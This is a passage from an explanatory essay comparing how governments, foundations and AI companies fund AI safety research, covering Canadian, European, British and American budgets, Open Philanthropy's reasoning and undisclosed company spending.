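Canada's 2024 budget gave a new AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package that mostly paid for computing power. That is C$10 million a year, a little less than the American centre's budget. The Canadian institute also helps fund Britain's Alignment Project.

The European Union has relied more on law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so companies pay for some of the testing, and that spending does not appear in public research budgets. The Union also funds research on "trustworthy" AI, a term that covers privacy and discrimination as well as control of AI systems. Counting all of that funding as safety research would greatly overstate the evidence that Europe is worried about losing control of AI.

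### The funder that used a number

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, came much closer to the reasoning that the legibility explanation describes. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, explained why it would make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He also argued that few other funders were working on the problem.

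Karnofsky's number was a subjective probability that a technology would arrive, not that it would cause a disaster. A funder needs further judgements to estimate the chance of disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten arrivals of transformative AI would end in catastrophe. Multiplying that by Karnofsky's 0.1 gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. A research programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would cut the chance by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Nobody can check any of the three inputs against a historical record.

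A foundation can act on such an argument because it has to convince very few people. Moskovitz and Tuna can spend their own money on a judgement they find persuasive, while a finance minister has to answer to taxpayers who do not share it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unexplained probabilities therefore has much less force against a donor than against a government.

The foundation's grants grew large by the standards of the field. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months, four times what the US centre receives in a year. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, was more controversial. The foundation gave $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped to influence how a leading developer handled safety, but the arrangement also tied the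 field's biggest independent funder to a company whose work its other grant holders might criticise.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has much more to give. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". It justified the second by comparing it to the cybersecurity industry, which grew up to protect banks and power grids from the dangers of the internet. In the announcement, it did not say how it would divide the money between the two areas or set a date for spending it. If resilience received even 1%, that would be $250 million, or 25 times the US centre's 2026 budget. The foundation's wealth consists mainly of its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can spend on protecting people from AI depends largely on how well OpenAI does.

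### What companies spend and do not disclose

AI companies have announced some grants for outside researchers, though the sums are small for companies of their size. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. That December OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered another $10 million.

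AI companies do most of their safety research in-house, and its cost is unknown. OpenAI came closest to a public commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI warned that such AI could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, but gave no probability. It never put a dollar figure on the promise that outsiders could check. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

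Even a company willing to publish its safety spending would have trouble deciding what to count. A developer might have 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year. Fifty of them study whether models deceive their users, 150 train models to refuse dangerous requests, and 300 train them to follow instructions. Following instructions is part of controlling AI, but it is also what customers pay for. The company could truthfully report spending $50 million, $200 million or $500 million on safety, depending on which groups it included.

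Field-wide totals therefore depend mostly on a choice companies make in private. The work looks badly neglected in a narrow count of public grants, but it could look well funded in a broad count of company spending. Neither count helps a government decide what to fund unless it knows which problems companies will solve for their own reasons.

### Paying the examiner

If the institutional explanation is right, those who gain from the research will fund it. AI companies gain from methods that make their products reliable and from public confidence in AI. They may also prefer research to restrictions, just as chemical companies did when they funded work on the ozone layer. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton might allow the industry to set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, under an accord between the White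 House and six AI developers.

Britain's programmes closely mix public and company money. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic provided computing power. Transformer reported that the project's advisory board initially included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from taxpayers and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab will still do much of its work with the products of two companies whose models AISI tests.

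None of this proves that company money has changed a result. The institute's budget comes from the government, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is only about 2% of the £240 million the institute received in 2025. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists companies as funders, along with philanthropic and public bodies such as Schmidt Sciences and Canada's institute. A scientist who thinks a grant is too closely tied to one company can apply to another funder, at least while several remain.

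Access to the most advanced AI systems is a harder problem than funding. Researchers can study these systems only if the companies let them, and the companies decide what outsiders may publish. At the November hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI in its research. Burnham answered that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. More public money would not secure that access on its own, but an institute that paid its own staff and owned its own computers could more easily refuse bad terms.

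The US House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill that would make permanent a shared federal pool of computers and data for AI researchers. Obernolte, who sponsored it, similarly feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### Whether the missing number keeps budgets small

Defenders of the legibility explanation can reasonably cite low US spending. The US centre's $10 million is about a thirtieth of NASA's 2024 planetary defence budget, although even the median superforecaster's estimate implies thousands of times more expected deaths from AI than from asteroids. In their view, public spending stays small because budget officials ignore a risk they cannot express as a rate.

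Britain is the main difficulty for this argument. Its £80 million a year is about $107 million, ten times the American figure, from an economy roughly an eighth the size. Both governments face the same risk, can read the same forecasts, and lack a trusted probability, so the lack of one cannot explain the gap between them.

Politics explains the gap better. Sunak adopted AI safety as a personal cause, and Burnham, from the rival party, credited him in November 2026 with creating a "global asset". The US institute began under President Biden, and his successor revoked the AI order that had set much of its work. Most leading developers are American, so Britain also risks less by examining them closely.

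Obernolte came closer than any other legislator to complaining about a missing number, but he was talking about costs. He withdrew his $100 million amendment after conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" for the centre to do its job. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to risk delaying the bill. In Roll Call's account, neither man mentioned the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Obernolte could not have used an agreed probability to work out how many specialists to hire.

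Officials could work out that cost from the tasks involved. Suppose that testing one model takes ten specialists three months, and each specialist costs $300,000 a year. One test then costs 10 × 0.25 × $300,000 = $750,000, and testing 30 models a year costs $22.5 million. None of these invented figures depends on how dangerous AI is. Asteroid researchers benefited from the same kind of calculation, because engineers could work out what telescope the 140-metre goal required and what it would cost. Alignment research has no agreed goal of that sort, and nobody can say what it would cost to make a superhuman AI safe, since nobody knows how to do it.

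Some analysts think uncertainty is itself a reason to spend. In issue 473 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes a paper by the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. If a method for checking whether other countries are obeying an AI treaty would take five years and $100 million to develop, and needing it without having it would cost $10 billion, then developing it is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is more than 1%. As in break-even analysis, someone still has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold.

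The lack of a frequency estimate may have influenced what governments fund more than how much they spend. An official who cannot estimate how often people would lose control of AI can still describe cyberattacks, Chinese models and lost export sales, the reasons given in NIST's request. Money justified this way tends to go to testing AI for hacking and weapons skills. Research on control gets a smaller share, even in Britain, where the Alignment Project's £27 million is about a ninth of what the 2025 review gave the institute that runs it.
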